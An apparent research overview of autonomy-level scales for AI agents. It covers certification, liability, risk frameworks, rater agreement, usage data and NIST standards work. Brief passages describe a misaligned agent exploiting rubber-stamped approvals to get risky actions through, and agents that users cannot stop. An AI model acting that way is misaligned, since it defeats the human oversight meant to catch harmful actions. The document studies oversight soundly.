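| L1, operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports | Managing the plan; starting or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Both work on the plan; the agent reads reports while the user analyzes data | Editing the agent's work; taking over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
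| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which topics to explore | Giving detailed feedback and asking for changes | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| L4, approver | The agent chooses its sources and methods, and asks for a password or a final go-ahead | Approving consequential actions; deciding in advance which ones need approval | Devin, SWE-agent |
| L5, observer | The agent produces the whole report alone | Reading the activity log; an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

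L2 and L3 differ in whether the user can take over. An L2 user can rewrite a paragraph in the shared document, whereas an L3 user may have to ask the agent to rewrite it. L3 and L4 differ in what the agent asks the user. An L3 agent might ask what the report needs to achieve, while an L4 agent picks a bulleted format and asks the user to confirm it.

The role names can be misleading. A person who approves every action is closer to an L1 operator than to an L4 approver, who hears from the agent only occasionally. An agent that works alone is also not necessarily L5, because at L5 the user can intervene only by shutting the agent down.

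Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they think an L5 agent might be justified in a sealed test environment, where its mistakes can't affect the outside world, or on material so complicated that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

These roles are much more informative than ISO's levels about what it is like to use an agent. But they combine the agent's behavior with the controls in its interface, and an agent can match one level in its behavior and another in its controls. A coding agent may ask the developer almost nothing, as at L4, while the developer can still open any file and edit the agent's work, as at L2.

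### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate. A government agency, nonprofit or company independent of the developer would issue it. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment.

To get a certificate, a developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where other developers and agents can read it.

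Agents might need to know each other's autonomy levels because some combinations work badly. A team of only L1 agents would wait forever for someone to assign work. L5 agents might hardly communicate with each other, which would make the team hard to steer or debug.

Changing the agent can void its certificate. For example, Feng and colleagues note that adding a tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also void the certificate. The developer would then have to repeat certification, although the certifier could review a minor update more quickly.

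This would be a heavy burden for developers of current products. A developer that changed its model, prompts or tools every two weeks would need 26 renewals a year. Many users also add their own tools, so an agent could lose its certificate on a customer's computer without the developer knowing.

A certified maximum would also reveal little about a product with adjustable settings. If a coding agent has a switch for full auto-approval, its certificate has to allow for customers who turn it on. An insurer would see the same L4 or L5 certificate for a bank whose staff approve each command and a start-up that uses full auto-approval. Developers could solve this by certifying a separate version without the switch, which the bank would have a good reason to buy.

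Despite these problems, the certificate would fill a gap because the certifier would require evidence of how the agent behaves. Under SAE's J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level according to its own design intent, which helped Tesla avoid California's testing rules.

### A profile with four scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control. "Capacity" makes this partly a measure of capability, unlike the design choice that Feng and colleagues grade. Their scale refers to the principal, meaning the person or group (or sometimes another AI system) that directs the agent:

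- A.0, no autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it can do one automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2, partial: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control.
- A.3, intermediate: it can do most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
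- A.5, full: it can do everything without oversight.

"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" adds three other scores to autonomy, on the view that autonomy alone isn't enough to describe an agent. Efficacy (E) is how much the agent can affect its environment. Goal complexity (GC) rises from a single direct goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order. Generality (G) rises from one task, such as a single game, to everything a human mind can do.

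The efficacy score depends on the agent's power and the environment it acts in. An agent with a few minor actions scores E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it affects the world only through people, and E.3 if it can move physical objects. An agent with comprehensive control scores E.3, E.4 and E.5 in those three environments. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in all of them.

They used these scores to describe four systems:

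| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude both score A.3 for autonomy, but the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game, whereas Claude could send an email or change a file. A regulator who knew only their autonomy scores would have no reason to treat them differently.

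The efficacy score has no separate category for direct action through software. A coding agent that deletes a company's live database isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out the deletion, and moves no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude's environment as mainly "mediated", meaning that Claude affects the world through people, and add that it can act more directly through other software. Most agents in 2026 act directly through software, so this probably needs its own column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel presented the matrix as initial guidance and expected to refine it.

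### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose an online shop finds that its checkout page charges some customers twice, and it asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent finds the fault, plans a repair, edits a test copy of the site and runs the tests. The shop's developer can choose among three settings. The grades below are one reading of each scale's definitions:

| Setting | ISO/IEC 22989 (0 to 6) | Feng and colleagues (L1 to L5) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0 to A.5) |
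|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action | 2 | L1 or L2 | A.2 |
| Asks only before changing the live site | 4 | L4 | A.3 |
| Never asks, but the developer can interrupt | 5 | L4 or L5 | A.4 |

With the middle setting, the agent is at Level 4 on ISO's scale, and at L4 and A.3 on the other two. Even the two 4s have different meanings, since L4 is one step below the top of its scale and ISO's Level 4 is two steps below the top of its scale.

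The agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale is least certain when it asks for approval before every action or never asks. In the first case, the developer approves each action, as at L1, but the agent also makes the plan, which an L1 agent leaves to its user. In the second, it behaves like an L5 agent, but the developer can interrupt and correct it, which L5 rules out.

Another reason the last column is uncertain is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what a system can do. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a single grade, A.3, without specifying its approval settings, so a strict reader could give the shop's agent the same grade in every row.

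Osmani's scale for coding agents introduces a bigger disagreement. At Level 1, the agent edits files and runs commands but asks before it does "anything consequential". Feng and colleagues list approval for consequential actions as a required control at L4. A buyer comparing a Level 1 agent with an L4 agent might expect very different levels of autonomy but find that both ask for permission at the same moments.

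Advocates of early agreement could cite this table, but it also shows why agreement would be difficult. The scales measure different things, so renumbering their levels wouldn't remove the differences.

### Liability that follows control

A policy brief from Interface by Soder, Smakman and colleagues makes the most developed legal argument for levels. Under negligence law, people are liable for harm if they failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Users can take care only over things they control. If an agent chooses its own steps and never consults the user, the user has little chance to stop a bad one, while the developer could have built in limits. An agreed level would give courts a rough guide to how much control the user and the developer each had.

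Soder, Smakman and colleagues describe a five-level scale on which users would bear most of the liability at the lowest level and developers would bear more of it at the highest. They suggest that strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution, might suit some Level 5 agents. They also expect that holding developers to a higher standard of care at Level 5 would create a useful incentive, because developers might then prefer to build Level 3 or 4 agents that ask before spending money.

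The brief is inconsistent about the level at which responsibility begins to shift away from users. In its summary, responsibility moves towards developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, users are in charge at Levels 1 to 3 and liability moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5. If a Level 3 agent deletes a client's database, the summary suggests that the developer may share the blame, while the main text suggests that most of it falls on the user.

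Soder, Smakman and colleagues also acknowledge a moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, a careless company could choose the most autonomous agent available and expect somebody else to pay for the damage. They would therefore hold users responsible for choosing an agent sensibly, more so than users of self-driving cars in Britain, where a regulator has to authorize the car first. An agent's autonomy level would then be only one piece of evidence about who should pay, because courts would also consider how carefully the user chose the agent.

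The incentive to add approval steps could also backfire. A developer could move an agent down a level, and shift liability to the user, by adding an "approve" button that most users click without reading. Feng and colleagues warn of such rubber-stamping at L4, and add that a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with its user's) might exploit it to get risky actions approved.

A draft law in Utah tackles this directly by defining what counts as a review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text, which the state's AI office posted in November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has three classes of medical AI:

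- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system acts before a provider reviews the action, but only within a protocol that people wrote and approved beforehand.
- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, treat a patient or prescribe a drug "without meaningful review".

A review is meaningful only if the provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. A doctor who clicked "approve all" on fifty prescriptions would presumably not meet this requirement. The office calls the text "not set in stone", but it shows that legislators can write classes for one field without waiting for a general scale, and define the human's role more carefully than most such scales do.

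Liu and Liu have a more basic objection to a product's level as a basis for liability. They classify each pair of a task and an action, because one medical system may do several things with different amounts of authority. For example, software that helps people manage diabetes might do the following:

| Task and action | Level | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a change of diet to the doctor | A1, advice | Nothing to execute |
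| Preparing a new insulin prescription | A2, human-confirmed execution | The doctor, for this patient and this prescription |
| Reordering test strips | A3, bounded delegated action | Nobody at the time; the clinic set the limits in advance |

If a patient receives too much insulin, the court needs to know who authorized the prescription. A single autonomy level for the product might instead reflect the software's freedom to reorder test strips, which is irrelevant to the case. Liu and Liu would record the software's permissions in an "automation scope of practice", similar to the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do, and would reduce or withdraw them if the conditions that justified them no longer held.

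This unit is better for deciding who was at fault, but a hospital might have to classify hundreds of such pairs and keep the classifications up to date. Liu and Liu themselves ask for independent tests of whether that burden is manageable.

### Levels and risk assessment

Regulators who can't tell agents apart have to treat them alike, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue creates needless barriers for harmless agents and leaves dangerous gaps for others. With autonomy levels, an A.1 agent might need only a periodic review, while an A.4 agent might need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it.

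Levels could also help testers decide what to test. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer of L4 or L5 agents should test long-term planning most thoroughly, because nobody corrects a bad plan along the way. For L2 and L3 agents, testing whether the agent asks for input when it should is more important.

An agent's autonomy level is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares two tools at the same level of autonomy. One summarizes documents for office staff, and the other explains a consent form to people deciding whether to join a trial. The first tool's mistakes might waste an afternoon, but the second's could lead someone to accept a medical risk they didn't understand. The review therefore proposes basing the amount of oversight on both autonomy and impact.

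An example from Feng and colleagues weakens the case for relying on levels, even for two agents with the same task. Under some AI companies' safety policies, an agent counts as more dangerous if it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue. An L5 agent might succeed at such a task while an L4 agent fails because it stops for approval. If one click from a user lets the L4 agent finish, the two are about equally risky. Feng and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to examine autonomy in more detail, but it also means that a full step on their scale can make hardly any difference to safety.

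The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* combines the five user roles with other information to assess an agent's risk. ARC rates L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. It also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data, the reach of its actions and whether they can be undone. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset it.

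As a result, the user's role has relatively little effect on the risk tier. An L1 agent that only answers questions is high-risk if it reads tightly regulated data. L3 and L4 matter only in borderline cases between low and medium risk, and L5 is the only role that can determine the tier by itself. Autonomy levels were evidently considered useful enough to include in ARC, but not reliable enough to be the main basis for the assessment.

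Porter and colleagues go further with INSYTE, a framework that scores an AI system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions:

- Underspecification is how far the system works from examples or broad goals rather than explicit rules.
- Adaptiveness is how well it copes with uncertainty and change.
- Breadth and depth describe the range and complexity of its functions.
- Diversity and dynamism describe how varied its environment is and how much it changes.
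- Independence from intervention and independence from oversight describe how little it depends on human control.

They argue that a single scale combines these characteristics arbitrarily and leaves many possible systems without a suitable level. They cite carmakers' "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" labels as a sign that the driving levels lack detail. The problem is worse for agents because they can switch between very different tasks and often work from a vague goal, and few single scales account for either.

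INSYTE has six possible scores on each of eight dimensions, which allows 6^8, or about 1.7 million, patterns. That is enough detail for an engineer who wants to understand one system, but a rule can't have 1.7 million categories, so someone would still have to decide which patterns need a permit.

More scores also give reviewers more chances to disagree. If two reviewers agreed on each dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all eight only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Porter and colleagues tested INSYTE in two rounds with people from various fields, and report in a summary that the feedback showed it had significant potential for communication. Customers may still find two eight-pointed charts harder to compare than two numbers.

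Most profiles contain a scale, so the two approaches overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile includes a scale from A.0 to A.5, and ARC includes the five user roles. *ASTELD* scores agents on six axes, one of which covers autonomy and human control, and it builds partly on Interface's five levels. It allows a range of values on some axes when a product's common settings differ. People who prefer profiles could still benefit from an agreed autonomy scale, as long as nobody used it as the only score.

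### Honest product claims

Common definitions would make some exaggerated claims easier to spot. Reavis, of the Cloud Security Alliance, asks how a company can explain its agents to its board or insurer when there is no common framework for describing them. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how buyers who don't know a data agent's limits may reject correct results or rely on wrong ones, and how the vendor and the customer can each blame the other when something fails. These problems can reduce confidence in the whole market.

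As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose a scale from L0 to L5, modeled on SAE's. Its most important boundary is between L2, where people design the workflow and the agent carries out parts of it, and L3, where the agent designs the workflow under supervision. A vendor selling an "autonomous data scientist" would have to show that its product reaches L3.

The top of this scale illustrates the criticism by Zheng and colleagues, who want to separate capability from permission. At L4 nobody supervises the agent, and at L5 it also invents new methods of data science. Inventing methods requires more ability, but it doesn't necessarily require less supervision. An agent that invented a new method and then asked an analyst before using it wouldn't fit at either level.

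A single number also lets a vendor present ability as independence, or the reverse. Zheng and colleagues would grade capability and autonomy separately. They rate the most advanced coding agents at C4 for capability, so the shop's agent might be "C4, running at A3". Their A3 covers actions that a person approves and actions that a person can reverse, so the agent would be at A3 whether it asked before every edit or only before changing the live site. If it could change the live site without asking, its autonomy grade would rise to A4 while its capability grade stayed at C4.

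Giving two grades is more honest than giving one, but the vendor knows the agent's capability (the C grade), while the customer decides what to permit (the A grade). Vendors would probably advertise the C grade and leave customers to work out the A grade, the task they are likely to need the most help with. A rule on honest claims could address this by requiring vendors to also state the A grade at the default settings.

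Vendors have also started to write autonomy scales. Shift Technology's *ARISE* proposes a standard framework for AI agents in insurance, on the grounds that vendors can't describe their products honestly without common definitions. Shift Technology sells AI to insurers, so it would be grading its own products on its own scale. Common definitions may well be needed, but insurers would have good reason to want them written, or at least reviewed, by someone with less at stake.

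Other fields are adding their own scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and places the change from advice to delegated action at Level 3. That roughly matches Liu and Liu, whose A3 is the first level at which software acts without approval for the particular case. In ExxonMobil's scale, A3 is the first level at which agents act, often with approval. These groups wrote for very different purposes, but they all considered the move from advising to acting important enough to mark with a boundary. They disagree about whether an action that a person has approved belongs above or below that boundary.

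### Many agents at once

All these scales grade one system at a time, but some developers now run dozens of agents. Osmani faulted Yegge's ladder for mixing one agent's independence with a person's skill at running many. He proposes a separate axis for each, calling the first agency and the second orchestration. At the low end of orchestration, a developer runs one agent. In the middle, several agents work on separate copies of the code. At the high end, a coordinating agent takes jobs from a queue, assigns them to other agents and calls a person only when something goes wrong.

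A developer with 20 agents that each ask for approval every ten minutes receives 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Nobody can check code changes carefully at that pace. The developer would have much better control over one agent that asked only twice a day and explained its work properly. A scale that grades each agent separately would wrongly rank the 20 agents as under closer control, because each has low autonomy by itself.

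Developers can reduce the number of requests people receive by having another agent handle approvals, but this creates another problem for the scales. Osmani describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval. Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be an AI system, so the agent being reviewed could remain at L4 even with no human approver. Their definition is consistent, but an insurer who read "L4, user as approver" would probably assume the user was a person.

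A system of agents can also be more capable than any agent in it. Each specialized agent in ExxonMobil's data-repair system is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it can plan and coordinate a complete repair. Zheng and colleagues therefore grade the whole system. ARC gives a group the highest risk tier of any agent in it, and gives a separate high score to an agent that directs a fleet. Both rules are sensible, but they require someone to decide which agents belong to the system, which is hard when agents from different companies use each other's services for only a few hours.

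After separating the two axes, Osmani still described six levels, from an assistant that makes suggestions to systems that run many agents. He said that a person's level captures both axes because orchestration becomes important only near the top. That is convenient for a programmer who wants to know what to learn next, but it doesn't work for a developer with 20 cautious agents, who is near the top of one axis and the bottom of the other.

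## What happens when the levels are applied to working agents

Feng and colleagues explained their five user roles with an imaginary agent. In February 2026, a team that included Kevin Feng, the scale's first author, published autonomy levels for real products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index records 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including its autonomy level, its price, its tools and whether its user can stop it.

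Seven of the authors, including Feng, filled in the entries from public information, including documentation, demo videos and whatever they could see after opening an account. They didn't test how the agents behaved. The entries describe the products as of December 31, 2025, so some are probably out of date.

### Thirty products on one scale

The Index covers chat products with tools, browser agents that click and type on web pages, and enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues gave a typical range of levels for each type and a separate range for individual products:

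| Type of product | Typical levels | Example | Its levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (12 products) | L1 to L3 | Claude Code | L1 to L4 |
| Chat | L1 to L3 | ChatGPT Agent | L2 to L4 |
| Browser (5 products) | L4 to L5 | Perplexity's Comet | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise (13 products), during setup | L1 to L2 | HubSpot's Breeze | L1 to L3 |
| Enterprise, once deployed | L3 to L5 | HubSpot's Breeze | L5 |

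Enterprise products have two ranges because people are much more involved in building an agent than in running it. An employee might spend an afternoon choosing what the agent does when a supplier's invoice arrives. After that, each new invoice triggers the agent, and nobody needs to be present.

The ranges for single products are wide because each product offers several kinds of control. The AI Agent Index's online entry, *ChatGPT Agent*, gives a reason for each level. The user can take over and hand control back, as at L2. The agent can ask for feedback, as at L3, and sometimes carries on if the user doesn't answer, as at L4. Claude Code works much like a simple chatbot when it is only planning, but takes many steps on its own when the user turns on auto-approval. Its range, L1 to L4, rules out only one of the five levels, so a buyer learns very little from it.

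Staufer and colleagues also had to match two scales when choosing which products to include. They required intermediate autonomy (A.3) on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and equated it with L2. But an A.3 agent does most of its work independently and needs a person only for critical decisions, whereas an L2 agent shares the planning and the work with its user. A.3 seems closer to L4, where the user is an approver.

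### Checking the Level 5 placements

At L5, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. Few of the products that the Index places at L5 clearly fit this definition.

Comet has the highest levels of any browser agent in the AI Agent Index's case studies, but its entry, *Comet*, lists it as "unclear if L4 or L5" because the annotator hadn't seen it ask for approval. According to the entry, the user can also pause Comet at any time. Feng and colleagues describe pausing, which is more than an off-switch, as a control at L3.

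Comet does ask for approval before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* describes the update that added these requests, which came out before the Index's cut-off date. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* also mentions them. An agent that interrupts its user only for consequential actions is at L4 by definition. The annotator probably missed the requests because an observer who never tries to buy anything won't see the request for approval.

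Enterprise agents that run in the background are better candidates for L5. On some platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the deployment, which is close to an emergency off-switch. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, including Breeze. An agent that nobody can stop falls outside the scale because it has even less human control than L5.

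It is also unclear who the user of such an agent is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. If a supplier's email triggers the agent, the user could be the supplier, who cannot turn it off, or the employee who set it up months earlier and can still rewrite its instructions.

Other authors would put the same kinds of agents much lower. Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents weren't yet in operation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, and places them at only L2 on a six-level scale by another researcher, Mirsky. To reach L3, an agent must recognize when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person. Asking for help raises an agent's level on Mirsky's scale but tends to lower it on the scale used in the Index.

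The difference between L4 and L5 can affect which controls an agent needs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels, so a company that copied Comet's range from the Index would have to guess which ones to apply.

### How often raters agree

At least one other annotator reviewed each entry in the Index. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. This rate doesn't show how often they disagreed about autonomy levels. Most of the fields hold plain facts such as the developer's name, and only 30 hold autonomy levels, so the 37 discrepancies could include all of those or none. Ranges also make agreement easier, because a reviewer who thinks that Claude Code is at L3 has no reason to object to "L1 to L4".

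Feng's involvement makes the placements more faithful to the scale, since Feng helped write the levels and knows what they were supposed to mean. But because of that involvement, we can't tell from the Index whether people unfamiliar with the scale would make the same placements.

A proper test would have several people grade the same products without seeing each other's answers. Researchers usually report the result as kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

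kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the autonomy levels of agent products in 2026. Two studies from that year give some idea of what one would involve.

For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work, then used explicit rules to sort 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale. For example, an answer that required approval before the AI acted went to L3, and one that let the AI act unless a person vetoed it went to L4. If an answer mentioned neither approval nor a veto, the rules allowed "L3–L4". A product with dozens of settings would be harder to grade than these written answers.

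*Grading the Graders* (2026) used AI raters to sort methods of checking AI reasoning into six levels. Agreement between the raters (kappa) was 0.445 when the rules were vague and about 0.77 to 0.84 after the author spelled out the boundaries. But kappa between an AI rater and the author never rose above 0.55. The raters applied the rules more like each other than like the author. If the same thing happened with autonomy levels, two certifiers could agree on a level that the scale's designers would reject.

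### Reading autonomy from the code

One way to reduce the guesswork is to look at how an agent is built. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers inspect the source code of ten applications made with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
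|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
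| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |

Much of this involves finding particular settings. AutoGen has one called "human_input_mode", which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". An inspector can read it in seconds, and the inspection can't cause an accident because the agent isn't running.

The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The low kappa for actions should be read with care because eight of the ten applications ended up with the higher score for actions. Raters who mostly guessed "higher" would often have matched by chance, which kappa corrects for. If the raters used the scores in the same proportions as the final results, they agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on orchestration. The kappas differ because the orchestration scores varied much more. Even so, an inspector's main job is to pick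 out the exceptions, and the raters did this poorly for actions.

Human involvement was also harder to judge than the setting suggests. In the Dream Team and GraphRAG applications, one sub-agent consults a person while the others work without one. Yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because the person is only a fallback in Dream Team but supplies the main input in GraphRAG. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools. They think the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

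Outsiders could inspect the code of only a minority of commercial agents. Of the 30 products in the Index, 23 are fully closed source, so an inspector would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to see the code. Feng and colleagues also object that code doesn't show how the agent and its user work together, though they consider inspecting it useful as a preliminary check.

### Testing with a person on standby

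Feng and colleagues propose what they call an assisted evaluation, which measures how much help an agent needs to do its job. The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and a passing score, and then works downward from L5:

1. The agent tries the tasks with no help. If it reaches the passing score, it is at L5.
2. If it fails, it tries again with a user who gives the kind of help an L4 user would, such as approving or rejecting actions.
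3. If it still fails, the user does more in each round, first as at L3 and then as at the lower levels.
4. When the agent passes, the evaluator reads the record of the user's involvement and assigns the level.

An L1 agent needs five rounds of testing. The evaluator can save some of this work by starting at the level they expect the agent to pass.

An agent's design and its test result can put it at different levels, because an agent may be required to ask for help it doesn't need. Suppose a developer builds a shopping agent that must get approval before it pays for anything. It is at L4 by design, because its user has to approve consequential actions. But if the passing score is 90% and the agent completes 92 of 100 tasks without help, it passes the first round, and its test result puts it at L5.

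It might seem that an agent built to ask for approval can't be tested alone. In practice the evaluator has to decide what happens to its requests, and the level depends on that decision:

| First round | Tasks completed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator turns approval requests off | 92 | L5 |
| Requests go unanswered, and 60 of the 100 tasks involve a payment | 40 at most | L4, if it passes once a user approves payments |
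| Requests go unanswered, and only 2 of the 92 tasks it can do involve a payment | 90 | L5 |

Leaving the requests unanswered gives the right level only if enough of the tasks involve payments. An agent's level can also change by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 92% would score below 90 on a set of 100 tasks about one time in six, and would then drop to L4. A better model could raise another agent's score from 88 to 92 and move it from L4 to L5, even if the developer left every approval rule in place.

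The opposite error is more dangerous. An agent might clean up a company's files overnight without consulting anyone and make the right choice 60% of the time. By design it is at L5, but it would fail the first round, and the evaluator would then test it with more and more help. If it passed with help, it would get a lower level, which would suggest that people supervise it closely.

Feng and colleagues present the method as an early idea, and the problem looks fixable. The evaluator could leave the agent's approval rules as customers will use them, make a user available in every round, and count the agent's requests. The evaluator could also report the success rate in a separate column, which would fit their argument that evaluators should measure autonomy separately from capability.

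### One product, many ways of using it

Even an accurately measured level describes an agent at only one setting, and users change the settings. Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best evidence of how much this matters. Claude Code's default setting, in which the user approves each action, is close to L1. But new users turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used the product 750 times did so in more than 40%. A label that gave only the default level would be wrong for those sessions.

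A label of "L4" wouldn't describe the experienced users well either, because they also interrupted more often (in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers). If interruptions were independent, then in typical sessions of about four turns, about 31% of experienced users' sessions would include at least one, compared with 19% of newcomers' sessions. Experienced users have given up one form of control and increased another, and a single number can't show both changes.

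The agent's own behavior also varies. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It offered the user a choice between approaches in about 35% of its stops, as an L3 agent would, and asked for approval or confirmation in another 11%, as an L4 agent would.

The longest stretches of work nearly doubled to over 45 minutes by early January, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new customers and a return to ordinary office work after the holidays may explain the decline. If a regulator had set a threshold at 40 minutes of unattended work, for example, the product would have crossed it because of who was using it and for what.

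These data are limited because they come from one company and mostly from software development, where people can check results fairly easily. Claude did much of the classifying, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People who like auto-approval may also be more likely to keep using the product, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that individual users changed their habits. Other companies' usage data raise similar concerns about independence. Perplexity published a study of its own agents in 2026, and three of the four authors work there, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

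Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the later study that Osmani cited on planning and execution, covers sessions up to April 2026 but doesn't update the figures on auto-approval. In those sessions, one instruction from a novice led to about five agent actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. The study leaves out sessions without a person at the keyboard, which are probably the most autonomous and which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

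Smaller studies suggest that one level doesn't fit even a single project. The developers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) wanted strict oversight of some files and actions and much lighter oversight of others. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine people who had built an AI model with the help of agents graded the agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of work. The agents reached L4 in running experiments and deploying the model but L2 in designing its architecture, so an average of L3 would have been wrong for both.

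An approval setting doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed said they checked the result after the agent finished, and respondents tended to supervise less as their confidence grew. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate. It recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A bank could also insert incorrect payments, blocked so that no money moves, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve nearly all of them, the agent is in effect making payments on its own, whatever autonomy level the bank has assigned it.

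## Standards for AI agents that set no autonomy levels

Before using an agent, a company has to decide which accounts the agent can access and what it may do there, even if the company is unsure of the agent's autonomy level. Much of the standards work on agents in 2026 concerns these decisions. Standards groups are writing rules for how agents identify themselves, get permission and exchange work, and they have made progress without a scale of autonomy.

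### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the agency warned that companies might adopt agents slowly if they couldn't trust them or connect them to other systems. It also wanted to secure American dominance in the technology. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three pillars:

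- For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and takes part in international standards bodies.
- For community-led protocols, it looks for obstacles that keep agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source development.
- For research, it studies how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security.

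NIST asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on agent identity by April 2. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular industries.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a laboratory demonstration, built from commercial products, of how a company could manage its agents' identities and permissions. The demonstration would exclude agents from unknown outside parties, which are probably the harder problem. The paper comes close to a scale in one passage, which describes a range from actions a person approves to actions an agent takes by itself, but it marks no levels in between. The launch documents don't define autonomy levels either.

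NIST received over 600 formal responses to the paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk. The demonstration was still in planning at the time of the talk. Between the paper and the talk, NIST published two posts on the subject. *Back to the Future*, published in August, drew on the responses and also used no levels. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on October 27.

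Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote the August post, think companies are repeating old security mistakes with agents. People give an agent their own password, so no one can tell from the records whether the person or the agent did something. Developers give agents long-lasting digital keys that give access to far more than the job requires, and leave those keys in unprotected files.

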